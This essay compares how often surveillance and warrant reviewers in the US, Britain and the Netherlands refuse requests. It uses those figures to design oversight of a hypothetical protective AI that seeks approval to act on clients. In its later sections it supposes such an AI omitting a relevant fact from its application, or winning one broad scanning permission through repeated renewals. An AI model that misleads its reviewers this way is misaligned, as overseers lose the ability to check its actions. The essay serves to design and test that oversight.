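The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress two counts for 2025. The courts' office counted 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. The judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The department counted 254 final applications and reported that the judges modified eight and denied none outright.

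According to the courts' figures, the judges refused 1.2 percent of requests outright but changed or refused at least part of 39 percent. According to the department's figures, they refused none and changed about 3 percent.

The three missing applications are probably the three that the court denied in full, which the government would have dropped before the final stage. Most of the missing modifications have a similar explanation. If a judge reads a draft and insists on 60 days of surveillance instead of 90, the government writes 60 into its final version. The courts' office then records a modification, while the department records an application that the judge approved unchanged. In an extreme example from the same letter, the government made three requests for business records in 2025, and the courts' office counted all three as modified while the department counted none.

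The courts' count is more informative but still rough. In its report on 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts treats an order as modified if the court shortens it, describes the target differently, changes the rules for handling what agents collect, or adds a reporting requirement. A minor change counts as much as a major one. The office excludes changes the government makes to its own application, such as adding facts to support probable cause after the court questions it. Making an applicant find better evidence may be the most useful thing a reviewer does, but neither count includes it unless the order also changes.

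The share of changed orders also varies from year to year. For 2024 the office listed 307 decisions on the same kinds of request. The judges modified 64 and denied 15 in part, together 26 percent, and denied none in full. The rise to 39 percent a year later could reflect stricter judges or weaker drafts, and the figures do not show which.

James Boasberg, who sat on the FISA court from 2014 to 2021 and presided over it for a time, defended it at a privacy conference in March 2026. Swift (2026), in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*, reports that he rejected that label and said judges require changes to about 20 percent of applications before approving them. That is close to the 21 percent of orders that the court modified in 2024. He said judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, rather than his wife, will be using a computer,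 or that a suspicious contact was not innocent. He also said that judges sign ordinary requests without writing an opinion. Outsiders can therefore count the changes, but they usually cannot read why a judge found the evidence sufficient.

None of these rates covers surveillance that needs no individual order. Under the program for collecting foreigners' communications, the court approves general procedures rather than individual targets. ODNI estimates that the program had 349,823 targets in 2025, while the court's individual orders for electronic surveillance covered fewer than 1,000 people. The FBI also made about 29,000 requests for records that year through national security letters, which it issues without a judge's approval.

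### Three minutes in Utah

Ordinary magistrates get much less scrutiny than the FISC. The largest empirical study of how American judges review warrant applications is *Unwarranted Warrants* (June 2025), by the law professors Miguel de Figueiredo and Dane Thorley and the linguist Brett Hashimoto. They knew of only four others from the previous 45 years. Utah's police apply for warrants through an electronic system that keeps the text of each affidavit and records when a judge opens the application and when the judge decides it. The researchers analyzed more than 33,000 applications, sorted them by type, length and complexity, and calculated how long each review took.

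Judges approved 93 percent of the applications on first submission and 98 percent eventually. The median review took three minutes. In one case out of ten, a judge opened, reviewed and approved the application within sixty seconds.

After allowing for length and complexity, the researchers concluded that judges had not read many of the approved warrants carefully, or had not read them in full. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 750 words, or about a page and a half, in three minutes. The affidavit for the Maryland house, which an appeals court found inadequate, ran to 21 pages. The researchers also read a random sample of the approved warrants and found some for which the review had clearly failed.

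The article begins with Breonna Taylor, whom Louisville police shot dead in her home in March 2020 after breaking down the door. A judge had approved the raid in advance and, according to press reports cited in the article, signed five such warrants in twelve minutes.

Utah's judiciary disputes the study. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers chose not to make the corrections it suggested. It also said that its own data show judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

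An average review time of 12 minutes and a median of three can both be right, because a few long reviews raise the average, or mean, much more than the median, which is the middle value. If ten reviews take 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 7, 25 and 70 minutes, the median is 3 and the mean is 12. KSL NewsRadio added to the confusion by calling the study's three-minute median an average.

The judiciary's 12-minute figure therefore does not refute the finding that half of all reviews take three minutes or less. The judiciary's complaint about inaccurate data is potentially more serious, because bad timestamps could distort the median too. But the quoted statement does not describe the errors or give an alternative median or approval rate.

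### A researcher in the room

Magistrates decided just as fast before they had computers. In *The Search Warrant Process*, Van Duizend, Sutton and Carter (1984) studied seven American cities under code names such as River City, because some officials would only take part anonymously. They examined more than 900 cases in which police had obtained a warrant, and interviewed police officers, prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges. One researcher moved to River City for three and a half months, and the team watched officers there present 84 applications to magistrates.

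The median proceeding lasted two minutes and twelve seconds, according to *Unwarranted Warrants*, and magistrates decided 65 percent of the applications in about two and a half minutes or less. If the researchers' presence had any effect, it probably made the magistrates slower and more careful than usual.

Van Duizend and colleagues also noted that earlier research had found refusals to be very rare, and that officers shopped around for a magistrate they liked. A strict magistrate might therefore refuse few requests because officers took the doubtful ones elsewhere. Police conducted the vast majority of searches without a warrant, usually with the suspect's consent or while making an arrest. Many officers said they didn't apply for warrants because of the delay and inconvenience.

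### Wiretaps

Wiretap orders have stricter conditions than search warrants, yet judges refuse them even less often. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 wiretaps that judges authorized, 873 federal and 862 state. The law requires the Administrative Office to count denials as well as approvals, but its summary for 2025 mentions none.

*Title III Wiretap Orders*, a table from the privacy group EPIC, shows that judges denied 13 wiretap requests and authorized 47,795 from 2000 through 2018, or about one denial for every 3,700 authorizations. In 2018 alone, they denied two and authorized 2,937. The average wiretap cost almost $93,000 in 2025, and this expense may discourage weak applications.

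The length of the orders suggests that judges rarely shorten them either. In 2025 the average original order ran for the full 30 days the law allows, and so did the average extension. Judges granted 1,242 extensions that year. In one California drug investigation they extended an order ten times, so the wiretap lasted 330 days.

### Britain

In Britain, many of the most intrusive forms of surveillance need two approvals. A minister or senior official first approves a warrant, and then a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, decides whether it can take effect. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), published by the commissioners' own office, IPCO, records 13 refusals.

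Judicial Commissioners refused 13 of the 7,215 requests they considered under the powers for which the report counts their refusals, or 0.2 percent. Dividing those 13 refusals by the report's total of 363,656 warrants and authorizations gives a misleading rate of 0.004 percent. About 346,000 of the authorizations were for communications data, such as records of who called whom, and the commissioners decide only a few of those.

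Eight of the 13 refusals concerned warrants to interfere with computers and phones. Another three were among the 144 requests to keep material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality, a refusal rate of about 2 percent, which is far above the overall rate. In 93 cases the commissioners asked for more information before deciding, and most of those applicants then supplied enough or revised the request. Commenting on the previous year's figures, IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* attributes the small number of refusals to careful applicants and rigorous commissioners. IPCO is the commissioners' own office, so this explanation is not independent.

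### The Netherlands

The Dutch review board for intelligence powers refuses more often. Two of its three members have long experience in the courts, and the third is a technical expert. When a minister approves a request from either Dutch intelligence service, the board decides whether the approval is lawful, and the service normally has to wait for that decision. The board asks whether the intrusion is necessary, proportionate and as narrowly targeted as possible, and whether a less intrusive method would work.

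The TIB, as the board is known, reported 4,615 requests for 2025 and found 206 of them, or 4.5 percent, unlawful, up from 3.6 percent in 2024. The services later revised almost 70 percent of the rejected requests, often by narrowing them, and the board approved the new versions. The remaining 60, or 1.3 percent of all requests, never got approval. Some concerned people or companies that the services did not consider a threat but hoped to get information from.

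More than half of the 206 refusals were at least partly about proportionality. But many were avoidable, because the services had left out information or failed to describe the intrusion fully. Such mistakes accounted for more than a quarter of the refusals for the civilian service and about 15 percent for the military one. The TIB partly blames decisions, mainly by the civilian service, to do less internal legal checking before applying. A refusal rate can therefore rise because applicants have become less careful, even if the reviewer is no stricter.

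In May 2025 the country's highest administrative court overturned one of the board's refusals because the board had misunderstood how widely the minister meant the service to use its powers and how the service would reduce the data it collected. For 2.9 percent of requests, the services used an urgent procedure that lets them act before the board reviews the minister's approval. The board found four of those claims of urgency unlawful but only recorded the violations.

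### The rates side by side

The table's last column includes the full refusals. For Utah and the Netherlands, a full refusal means the applicant never got approval, even after revising the request. The first FISC row predates the broader count, so it isn't comparable with the later ones.

| Reviewer and period | What the count covers | Requests | Refused in full | Changed, questioned or refused at any stage |
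|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISC, 1979–2012 | Final applications only | 33,954 | 0.04% | About 1.5% |
| FISC, 2017 | All types of application, including dropped drafts | 1,614 | 1.6% | About 29% |
| FISC, 2024 | Surveillance and searches, including dropped drafts | 307 | 0% | 26% |
| FISC, 2025 | Surveillance and searches, including dropped drafts | 257 | 1.2% | 39% |
| FISC, 2025 | Surveillance and searches, final applications only | 254 | 0% | 3% |
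| Utah judges, about three years | Electronic warrant applications | Over 33,000 | 2% | 7% |
| US judges, 2018 | Wiretap orders granted or denied | 2,939 | 0.07% | No figure |
| British Judicial Commissioners, 2024 | Requests under powers where they can refuse | 7,215 | 0.2% | About 1.4% |
| Dutch review board, 2025 | Requests that a minister had already approved | 4,615 | 1.3% | 4.5% |

A company that runs a protective AI could choose between counts in the same way. Suppose a reviewer sends back 40 of the system's first 100 requests and approves the rest, and the system then corrects those 40 and gets them all approved. The company could truthfully report an approval rate of 60 percent, counting first drafts, or 100 percent, counting final ones. Whoever requires the review should decide beforehand which drafts count and have the reviewer, not the company, publish the figures.

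## Does near-total approval show that review is a formality?

Strict review can itself produce a high approval rate, because applicants who expect it have good reason to drop their weak requests and fix the rest before submitting them. If this is common, even a reviewer who catches nearly every bad request will approve nearly everything, since few bad requests arrive. The FISC's figures and Utah's 98 percent approval rate are both consistent with this explanation.

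Some applicants prepare carefully. Benner and Samarkos (2000), in *Searching for Narcotics in San Diego*, examined 122 drug warrants that judges issued in the first half of 1998. A legal adviser had checked 98.4 percent of the affidavits before a judge saw them. In about two-thirds of the applications, the police had arranged a controlled buy, in which officers usually search an informer, watch the informer enter the house with money, and collect whatever drugs the informer brings out. Officers who expected no review might have skipped these steps, although another reason to take them is that prosecutors want evidence that will lead to a conviction.

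But applicants also learn which wording gets approved. Many San Diego officers wrote their affidavits with a computer program that supplied fill-in-the-blank paragraphs for more than 200 crimes. One paragraph stated that drug dealers frequently arm themselves, yet officers found firearms in only 14 percent of the searches. When the researchers asked a judge how the standard wording could show that a controlled buy had taken place, he said it couldn't and added, "You have to trust the officer." An applicant who has learned the right phrases may send as many weak requests as before, and the reviewer will find them harder to recognize.

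### Two reviewers who approve 98 percent

Suppose that every request is either justified or unjustified. Let *b* be the share of requests that are unjustified, *s* the share of those that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of justified requests that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Then

approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *s*)

The first part of the sum is the justified requests that the reviewer approves, and the second is the unjustified requests that the reviewer approves.

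A careful reviewer might receive few bad requests (*b* = 2%), refuse most of them (*s* = 90%) and rarely refuse a good one (*f* = 0.2%). A careless reviewer might receive many bad requests (*b* = 20%), refuse few of them (*s* = 6%) and refuse good ones more often (*f* = 1%). The table shows the outcomes of 10,000 requests to each reviewer.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
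| Unjustified requests received | 200 | 2,000 |
| Unjustified requests refused | 180 | 120 |
| Justified requests refused by mistake | 20 | 80 |
| Requests approved | 9,800 (98%) | 9,800 (98%) |
| Unjustified requests approved | 20 | 1,880 |
| Unjustified share of approved acts | 0.2% | 19% |

Both reviewers approve 98 percent of requests and refuse 200, but almost one in five of the careless reviewer's approvals should have been refusals. The approval rate alone cannot show which kind of reviewer an agency has, because it gives only one equation with three unknowns.

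The figures are invented, but it makes sense for a low *s* and a high *b* to go together. Suppose an officer gains 1 when a weak request is approved and loses 1 in wasted work when it is refused. On average, the officer then loses 0.8 by sending a weak request to the careful reviewer and gains 0.88 by sending one to the careless reviewer, so officers who know their reviewer is careful will hold back weak requests.

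### What approved searches find

The results of searches give some idea of how good the requests were. A single result is a poor guide, because a weak tip can turn out to be right and a strong one wrong. But over hundreds of searches, those made on good grounds should find evidence more often than those made on bad ones.

American police usually find evidence in more than 80 percent of their searches under warrants. When officers search without a warrant, on their own judgment that they have probable cause, they find it much less often, in some groups of searches only 12 percent of the time. Magistrates may not be responsible for much of this gap, because police tend to get warrants in planned investigations, after days of watching a house, and to search without one when something happens in front of them. Having to apply for a warrant may encourage better preparation, but comparing success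 rates cannot separate that effect from the difference between the cases.

The San Diego police did somewhat worse than 80 percent. They found the main drug they were looking for in 65 percent of the searches they carried out, and some drug in 74 percent. They never carried out, or never reported on, about a quarter of the warrants, so only 48 percent of all the warrants led to the main drug. Still, 65 percent is well above 44.52 percent, the average figure federal judges gave for probable cause, so most of the San Diego approvals were probably defensible.

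Some kinds of searches succeeded much less often than the average. Searches that followed an alert by a drug-detecting dog succeeded 92 percent of the time, but searches for rock cocaine found it only 41 percent of the time. Officers who searched within five days of getting the warrant found the main drug 80 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those who waited longer. Delayed searches for rock cocaine found it only 19 percent of the time, though there were few such cases. The evidence may have been good enough when the judge signed the warrant but stale by the time of the search. California let officers wait up to ten days, and a judge who knew these figures might have insisted on a shorter limit for rock cocaine.

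Judges had few ways to learn what came of the warrants they issued. Officers had to return each warrant to the court with a list of what they had seized, but for 37 percent of these lists, the judge who signed was not the one who had issued the warrant. Defendants did little to correct errors either. In the criminal cases that Benner and Samarkos could trace to a warrant, defendants filed only three motions to exclude evidence, and judges granted none. The lack of successful challenges is weak evidence that the warrants were sound, because every defendant charged with a drug offense in these cases pleaded guilty, and the good-faith exception makes a challenge unlikely to succeed even when the judge was wrong to approve the search.

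### Whether decisions depend on what judges read

A judge who reads every application properly should take longer over a long one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), Miguel de Figueiredo, one of the study's three authors, says that the correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a Utah judge spent on it was extremely weak. He thinks this points to "only doing a perfunctory reading." Judges might also weaken the correlation by reasonably skipping standard paragraphs they have seen many times, but details of the particular case are often mixed in with those paragraphs, and a judge who skims may miss them.

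Approval rates also vary between judges. According to a review of the Utah study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, some judges approved almost every application they received, while others approved less than 80 percent. Perhaps the strict judges received worse applications. But if officers took their weaker applications to lenient judges, the real difference in strictness is larger than it looks. The Utah researchers argue that, because most judges find fault with at least 4 or 5 percent of applications, a judge who approves all of them is probably missing some flawed ones.

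The same researchers do not conclude that Utah's judges rubber-stamp warrants, because the judges do send some applications back. They also acknowledge that officers learn what judges require, and that nobody has established what the approval rate should be. The differences between judges suggest that careful and careless reviewers can work in the same courthouse while the state's average looks respectable.

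### The Carter Page applications

In August 2016, the FBI was investigating whether people in Donald Trump's presidential campaign were coordinating with Russia, and its agents wanted a FISC order to monitor Carter Page, who had advised the campaign on foreign policy. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), lawyers at the FBI, the Justice Department or both decided that they needed more evidence that Page was a foreign agent, so the FBI did not apply at that time. This was anticipatory compliance, and the FISC's statistics do not record it. However, even a careful reading of an application is not enough if the applicant leaves out important facts.

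On September 19 the investigators received reports from Christopher Steele, a private consultant and paid FBI source, alleging that Page had recently dealt with Russian officials. Officials later said this material pushed the proposal "over the line". The FISC approved the surveillance on October 21 and renewed it three times. The FBI had looked for more evidence because it expected scrutiny, but this did not ensure that the evidence was reliable.

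The Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, found serious problems with all four applications. In *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, Horowitz (2019) counted seven significant errors or omissions in the first application and 17 by the last. Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told it about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI knew this, but none of the four applications mentioned it, even though one of those meetings overlapped with an allegation in the application. In January 2017 agents interviewed Steele's main source, whose account raised doubts about the reports, but all three renewals omitted those doubts.

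Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that the agents had misled the court on purpose, but did not accept their explanations either. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency. Horowitz declined to guess what the court would have done with accurate applications, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (2020) records the Justice Department's assessment that by the last two applications, "if not earlier," there was not enough evidence for probable cause.

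In the formula's terms, at least two of these four requests were unjustified, and the reviewers refused neither. The judges may still have read every page attentively, because an omission isn't visible on the page. So *s* depends on what a reviewer can find out as well as how carefully they read. For example, if the AI's application about the elderly client had left out the grandson who owns a house, a diligent reviewer would have had no reason to ask about a roof.

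CBS News' *Supreme Court declines ex-Trump campaign aide Carter Page's effort to revive lawsuit* reports that the government paid Page $1.25 million in April 2026 to settle his claims against it. Few other targets of intelligence surveillance learn enough to sue.

### Twenty-nine more applications

The Page case attracted scrutiny because of its politics, so it might have been an exception. To find out, the Inspector General's staff examined 29 other applications for surveillance of Americans, all of which the FISC had approved between 2014 and 2019. They compared each application with its Woods file, where FBI agents must keep a document supporting each factual statement. The FBI introduced these files in 2001, after the court complained about errors.

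The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that four of the 29 files were missing and the other 25 all had problems. After further checks, the Justice Department told the FISC about 209 errors in 27 of the applications. Many were wrong dates or small departures from a source, but others were more serious. One application said a person had expressed support for an organization but left out evidence that the remarks were meant to provoke the police. Another said someone had returned from a country of particular concern to counterintelligence agents, when the file named a country on a different continent.

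The department considered only four of the errors material, meaning capable of influencing the court's decision, and concluded that none had affected probable cause. The department's earlier *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers* had reported two material errors and said the findings "should instill confidence" in the FBI's use of its powers. The Jacksonville Free Press reported that the 29 applications contained more than 6,700 factual statements. By that count, about 97 percent of the statements were correct, although the average application contained seven errors.

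The website Lawfare warned against confusing technical errors like these with mistakes that would lead the court to approve surveillance without probable cause. This is a fair point, and it affects what we can infer from the audit about the two imaginary reviewers. If 19 percent of the FISC's approvals were unjustified, a random sample of 29 would include no unjustified approvals only about once in 450 tries. If the department is right that all 29 had probable cause, the court's approvals were probably much better than the careless reviewer's.

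There are three reasons to doubt that conclusion. First, the auditors chose the 29 applications by judgment, not at random. Second, the department that had made the applications decided which errors mattered, and the Inspector General expressed no opinion. Third, the auditors did not look for relevant facts missing from the applications. The blog emptywheel pointed out that checking Woods files is a poor way to find omissions, which were the worst fault in the Page applications. The audit is therefore better evidence about the FBI's record-keeping than about how many bad requests the court approved.

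### Seven years of phone records

A court can also approve a request that describes the facts accurately but may have no basis in law. Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the FBI ask the FISC for business records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. In May 2006 the government used it to ask for nearly all the calling records of certain large telephone companies. The records showed the numbers called and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The government argued that all the records were relevant because the National Security Agency (NSA) might find links to terrorists by searching the whole collection.

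A FISC judge agreed, and others renewed the order about every 90 days. By January 2014, 15 judges had approved the program a total of 36 times. None of them wrote an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed it until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders to the press.

The judges did impose limits, and in one episode they enforced them. NSA analysts were supposed to search the records only for numbers they had specific reasons to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the government admitted that the agency had been comparing new records every day with a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which only about 1,900 met that test. Judge Reggie Walton responded angrily, and for several months the agency had to get the court's approval for most of its searches. But the violation had gone on since 2006, through a series of renewals, and the court found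 out only because the government told it.

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published its findings on the program. Three of its five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorize it. They reasoned in part that a record could not be relevant to an investigation merely because it belonged to a collection that might prove useful. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The other two members disagreed about the law, as had a federal trial judge in New York. In May 2015 an appeals court overruled that judge, and Congress ended the bulk collection the same year.

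Reasonable lawyers disagreed about the program, so the judges who approved it were not necessarily careless. Still, 36 approvals are much weaker evidence than they seem. Judges who renewed the order knew that their colleagues had already approved the same program, and they heard only the government's side. If the first judge got the law wrong, every renewal repeated the mistake. The approvals are better counted as one decision that the court never properly reconsidered. An AI company could produce a similar run of approvals by getting one permission to scan all its clients' messages and renewing it every three months.

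### The refusal of January 2025

The FISC sometimes refuses FBI requests. In January 2025 it turned down a request to use a new surveillance technique, whose function remains secret. The court found that the FBI had not shown probable cause linking a foreign power or its agent to each of the "facilities or places" it wanted to monitor. ODNI (2025) announced the decision that July, when it released a censored version of the opinion.

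In March 2020, the court had ruled for the government on the same word. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Rosemary Collyer adopted a new interpretation of "facilities" and granted the FBI's application about 15 months after the FBI had submitted a draft. So the government could not be sure of either outcome, and at least one of the decisions took much longer than simply signing an application would have.

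Before refusing the technique in 2025, the court appointed an outside lawyer to address the new legal questions. No such lawyer argued against the phone-records program when the court first approved it. This suggests that hearing an opposing argument helps, although two cases about different laws cannot prove it.

The refusal shows that the court is able and willing to say no, which would be hard to explain if review were purely a formality. It is weaker evidence about *s* for ordinary applications, because a request for a new technique stands out and the law directs the court to give it extra attention. The Page applications, by contrast, sought a familiar kind of order, and the judges could not see what was wrong with them.

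### Why people miss rare bad requests

If anticipatory compliance works, a reviewer will spend most of the day reading sound requests. This creates a problem, because people can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a tool, a task loosely modeled on screening luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

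This seems to happen because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. Both habits make sense if the goal is to be right as often as possible. When only 1 percent of pictures contain a tool, someone who always answers "nothing here" is right 99 percent of the time.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) slipped test mammograms into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When about half the cases in a session showed cancer, radiologists missed 12 percent.

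Some of the effect may come from haste. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could go back and correct their last answer. In later experiments with harder pictures, people still missed many rare targets even with that option. Reading an affidavit also takes minutes and requires judging an argument rather than spotting an object in a picture. The exact percentages therefore don't transfer to magistrates, but it is plausible that anyone who has approved the last 200 requests will read the next one less suspiciously.

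Even with this effect, anticipatory compliance still reduces the number of bad requests that get approved, at least on these numbers. If the share of bad requests falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 16 to 30 percent as it did in the experiment, the reviewer lets through 30 bad requests out of 10,000 instead of 160. The danger comes later, if applicants notice that weak requests have started to succeed and send more of them. An officer who has never been refused might notice this fairly quickly.

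Reviewers also get more feedback when they refuse a good request than when they approve a bad one, because the applicant complains immediately about the refusal but usually no one objects to the approval. A reviewer who hears only complaints about refusals will probably learn to refuse less.

### Tests a designer could run

Whoever designs the review of an AI's requests can measure *s* by planting bad requests among the real ones, instead of inferring it from old court cases. Out of 20 planted requests, the careful reviewer would refuse about 18 and the careless reviewer about one, so even a small test would tell them apart.

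Airports already test their screeners with planted threats. Some X-ray machines add the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag and tell the screener afterwards whether they caught it. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Such a high failure rate could not be seen in the screeners' ordinary records, in which almost every bag passed without incident. A court system would need legal permission to test magistrates this way, because an officer who swore to invented facts would risk a perjury charge, but a company testing its own review service would not face that obstacle.

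Planted requests need to contain the same kinds of faults as real ones. Some should have obvious gaps, such as an estimate with no evidence specific to the client. Others should omit a relevant fact. The tester could copy the application about the elderly client, add a record to the system's log showing that the unknown number belongs to her grandson, and leave that record out of the request. A reviewer could catch the omission only by asking who owns the number or checking the log, so the test would show whether the reviewer does either. An outsider should write the planted requests, and the system must block any that the reviewer approves, so that nobody's messages are opened for a test.

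Planting bad requests also gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. If one request in ten is a planted bad one, bad requests are no longer rare. But reviewing the planted requests takes time, which could be a serious problem if real clients are waiting. Reviewers who learn to recognize the planted requests will also pass the test without reviewing the real ones any better.

Designers can plant sound requests too, to measure *f*. With both measurements and the approval rate, rearranging the formula gives the share of real requests that are unjustified:

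*b* = (1 − *f* − approval rate) / (*s* − *f*)

For the careful reviewer this gives a *b* of 0.018 / 0.898, or 2 percent, and for the careless one 0.01 / 0.05, or 20 percent. The careless reviewer's result is very sensitive to small errors in *s*. If *s* is really 11 percent instead of 6, *b* is 10 percent. A designer who finds that *s* is low should fix the review before trying to estimate *b* precisely.

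Another test is a blind review, in which a second reviewer decides a sample of the same requests without knowing the first reviewer's decisions. The overall rate of agreement is almost useless here. Two careful reviewers like the one in the table would agree 99 percent of the time, but two careless ones would still agree 96 percent of the time because both approve nearly everything. The refusals are more informative. If the reviewers' errors are unrelated, a second careful reviewer will refuse 81 of every 100 requests that the first one refused, while a second careless reviewer will refuse only four.

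Blind review cannot detect a mistake that both reviewers share, and the FISC judges may have shared one about phone records. To detect shared mistakes, a designer needs an outcome audit, which examines what happened after the reviewer approved the act. One kind of audit compares results with forecasts. If an AI estimated a 0.3 chance of fraud in each of 200 approved cases, about 60 should turn out to be fraud. If only 25 do, the AI has been overestimating the chance of fraud, and reviewers should see that record when they read its next application.

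Judging the AI only by its success rate would encourage it to apply only when it is almost certain, leaving many victims without help. A fuller audit would also check some clients about whom the AI never applied, with their consent. It would investigate a random sample of approved acts from the beginning, looking for facts the applications omitted. To avoid hindsight bias, the people who judge whether the original grounds were good enough should not know what the search found.

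The table shows what each test would find for the two reviewers.

| Test | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Refusals among 20 planted bad requests | 18 | 1 |
| Refusals repeated by a similar second reviewer, out of 100 | 81 | 4 |
| Unjustified acts in a full audit of 500 approvals | 1 | 96 |

As with approval rates, the company should not publish the results itself. An outside body could run the tests, publish every score, and announce in advance how low a score will suspend the AI's power to act on that reviewer's approvals.

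## Does a protective purpose weaken the requirement?

Most of the applicants described so far were looking for criminals or foreign agents. An AI that watches over an elderly client has more in common with a housing inspector, a child-welfare caseworker or a doctor who detains a suicidal patient. They also enter homes, take things away and confine people, but to prevent harm. In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court let a health inspector demand entry to a home without a warrant, largely because he was not looking for evidence of a crime. The Court reversed itself eight years later, but the warrant it then required was much easier to get than a criminal search warrant.

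### One warrant for a whole neighborhood

In November 1963 an inspector came to a San Francisco apartment building for a routine annual check. The manager told him that the ground-floor tenant, Roland Camara, was living in the back of his premises, which the building's permit did not allow. Camara refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. He refused twice more that month, and the city charged him with the crime of refusing an inspection.

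In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that San Francisco could not convict a tenant for refusing to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. Justice Byron White thought it odd to give people full protection only when the police suspect them of a crime. A tenant with an inspector at the door cannot tell whether the housing code requires inspecting that apartment, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has any authority. A magistrate can check these things. The city argued that public health depended on inspections. White answered that this justified inspections but did not justify skipping the warrant, because nobody had shown that inspections would fail if inspectors had to get one.

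However, the Court did not require evidence about Camara's own apartment. Faulty wiring cannot be seen from the street, and the tenant may not know about it, so inspectors who needed grounds for suspicion would miss many dangers. A magistrate may therefore issue the warrant if inspecting the home fits reasonable standards for inspecting the area, which can depend on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighborhood. White added that the public had long accepted such inspections, and that they invade privacy less than a police search because they are neither personal nor aimed at finding evidence of crime.

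The majority in *Frank* had already objected that a "synthetic search warrant" of this kind would weaken the Fourth Amendment. Justice Tom Clark, whose dissent appears with the companion case *See v. Seattle*, predicted that magistrates would issue the new warrants from printed pads with a space for the street number.

The critics were right that the Court had changed the meaning of probable cause. For an inspection, the city needs only a reasonable case for inspecting homes like the one in question, not a fair probability of finding anything there. If 5 percent of a district's old buildings have dangerous wiring, the city can get a warrant for every old building in the district, although 19 out of 20 inspections will find no dangerous wiring. The magistrate can still check that the city has a rule for which homes to inspect and that the home falls under it, which prevents an inspector from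 singling out a tenant he dislikes.

An area warrant would suit an AI's routine scan of its clients' payments. A reviewer could approve a published rule, such as checking every new payee who receives more than $500 in a month, and then verify that the system follows it. The same reasoning would not justify opening the client's messages, because White relied on inspections being impersonal, and a conversation with a grandson is very personal.

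### Consent under pressure

White expected most people to let inspectors in, and suggested that cities should normally seek a warrant only after someone refuses. Child-welfare agencies also ask for consent first, but they hardly ever go on to seek a court order. In 2022 ProPublica and NBC News reported that New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) handled an average of 56,400 cases a year from 2010 to 2020 and obtained fewer than 94 court orders a year to enter homes. That is about one order for every 600 cases. The rate per search is even lower, because each case involves at least one home search and often several.

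The number has risen only slightly since. According to a lawsuit described in the Urban Justice Center's *NYC Child Protection Agency Uses 'Coercive Tactics' To Bully Parents*, ACS sought 222 orders in almost 53,000 investigations in 2023, or 0.4 percent. New York is probably not unusual. All forty state agencies that gave detailed answers to a ProPublica and NBC News survey said they would seek an order, or call the police for help, only in the rare cases when a family refuses entry. None kept data on how often they get an order.

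ACS says the figures are low because parents almost always agree to a search. But it does not record how often they agree or object, and a parent may agree out of fear. Caseworkers can remove a child without a court order if they believe the child is in imminent danger. Former caseworkers said they told parents that they would keep coming back, or that a judge would put out "a warrant" on them, which made a search order sound like an arrest warrant. They said their supervisors never told them to explain that parents could refuse.

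In February 2019 caseworkers came to the home of Ronisha Ferguson, a nurse in the Bronx, after a tip that her eight-year-old son was missing school and had a bruise and a cut under his eye. The children said he had been hurt while playing. Ferguson had read online that she could keep the caseworkers out, and she told them to leave. At about 4:30 the next morning they returned with police officers, who threatened to arrest her, and the caseworkers took her two sons. Reporters found no court order for the removal, although the city disputes this. ACS, the city's child welfare agency, later argued that her refusal to cooperate suggested the boys might be in imminent danger.

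A month later a judge found that they were not and sent them home. By then the boys had told their mother that their foster parent was punching and shoving them, which ACS later corroborated. The judge eventually dismissed the case, ruling that hostility to the agency was not itself evidence of neglect.

After *Camara*, it is not a crime for a tenant to turn away an inspector who has no warrant, so a tenant who lets the inspector in has probably chosen to. Ferguson's refusal, however, became part of the case against her. A protective AI could put its client in the same position if she says the payments are a family matter and it treats that answer as a sign that a swindler has coached her. Sometimes a swindler will have coached her, but if agreement and refusal both lead to a search, asking her gives her no control over it.

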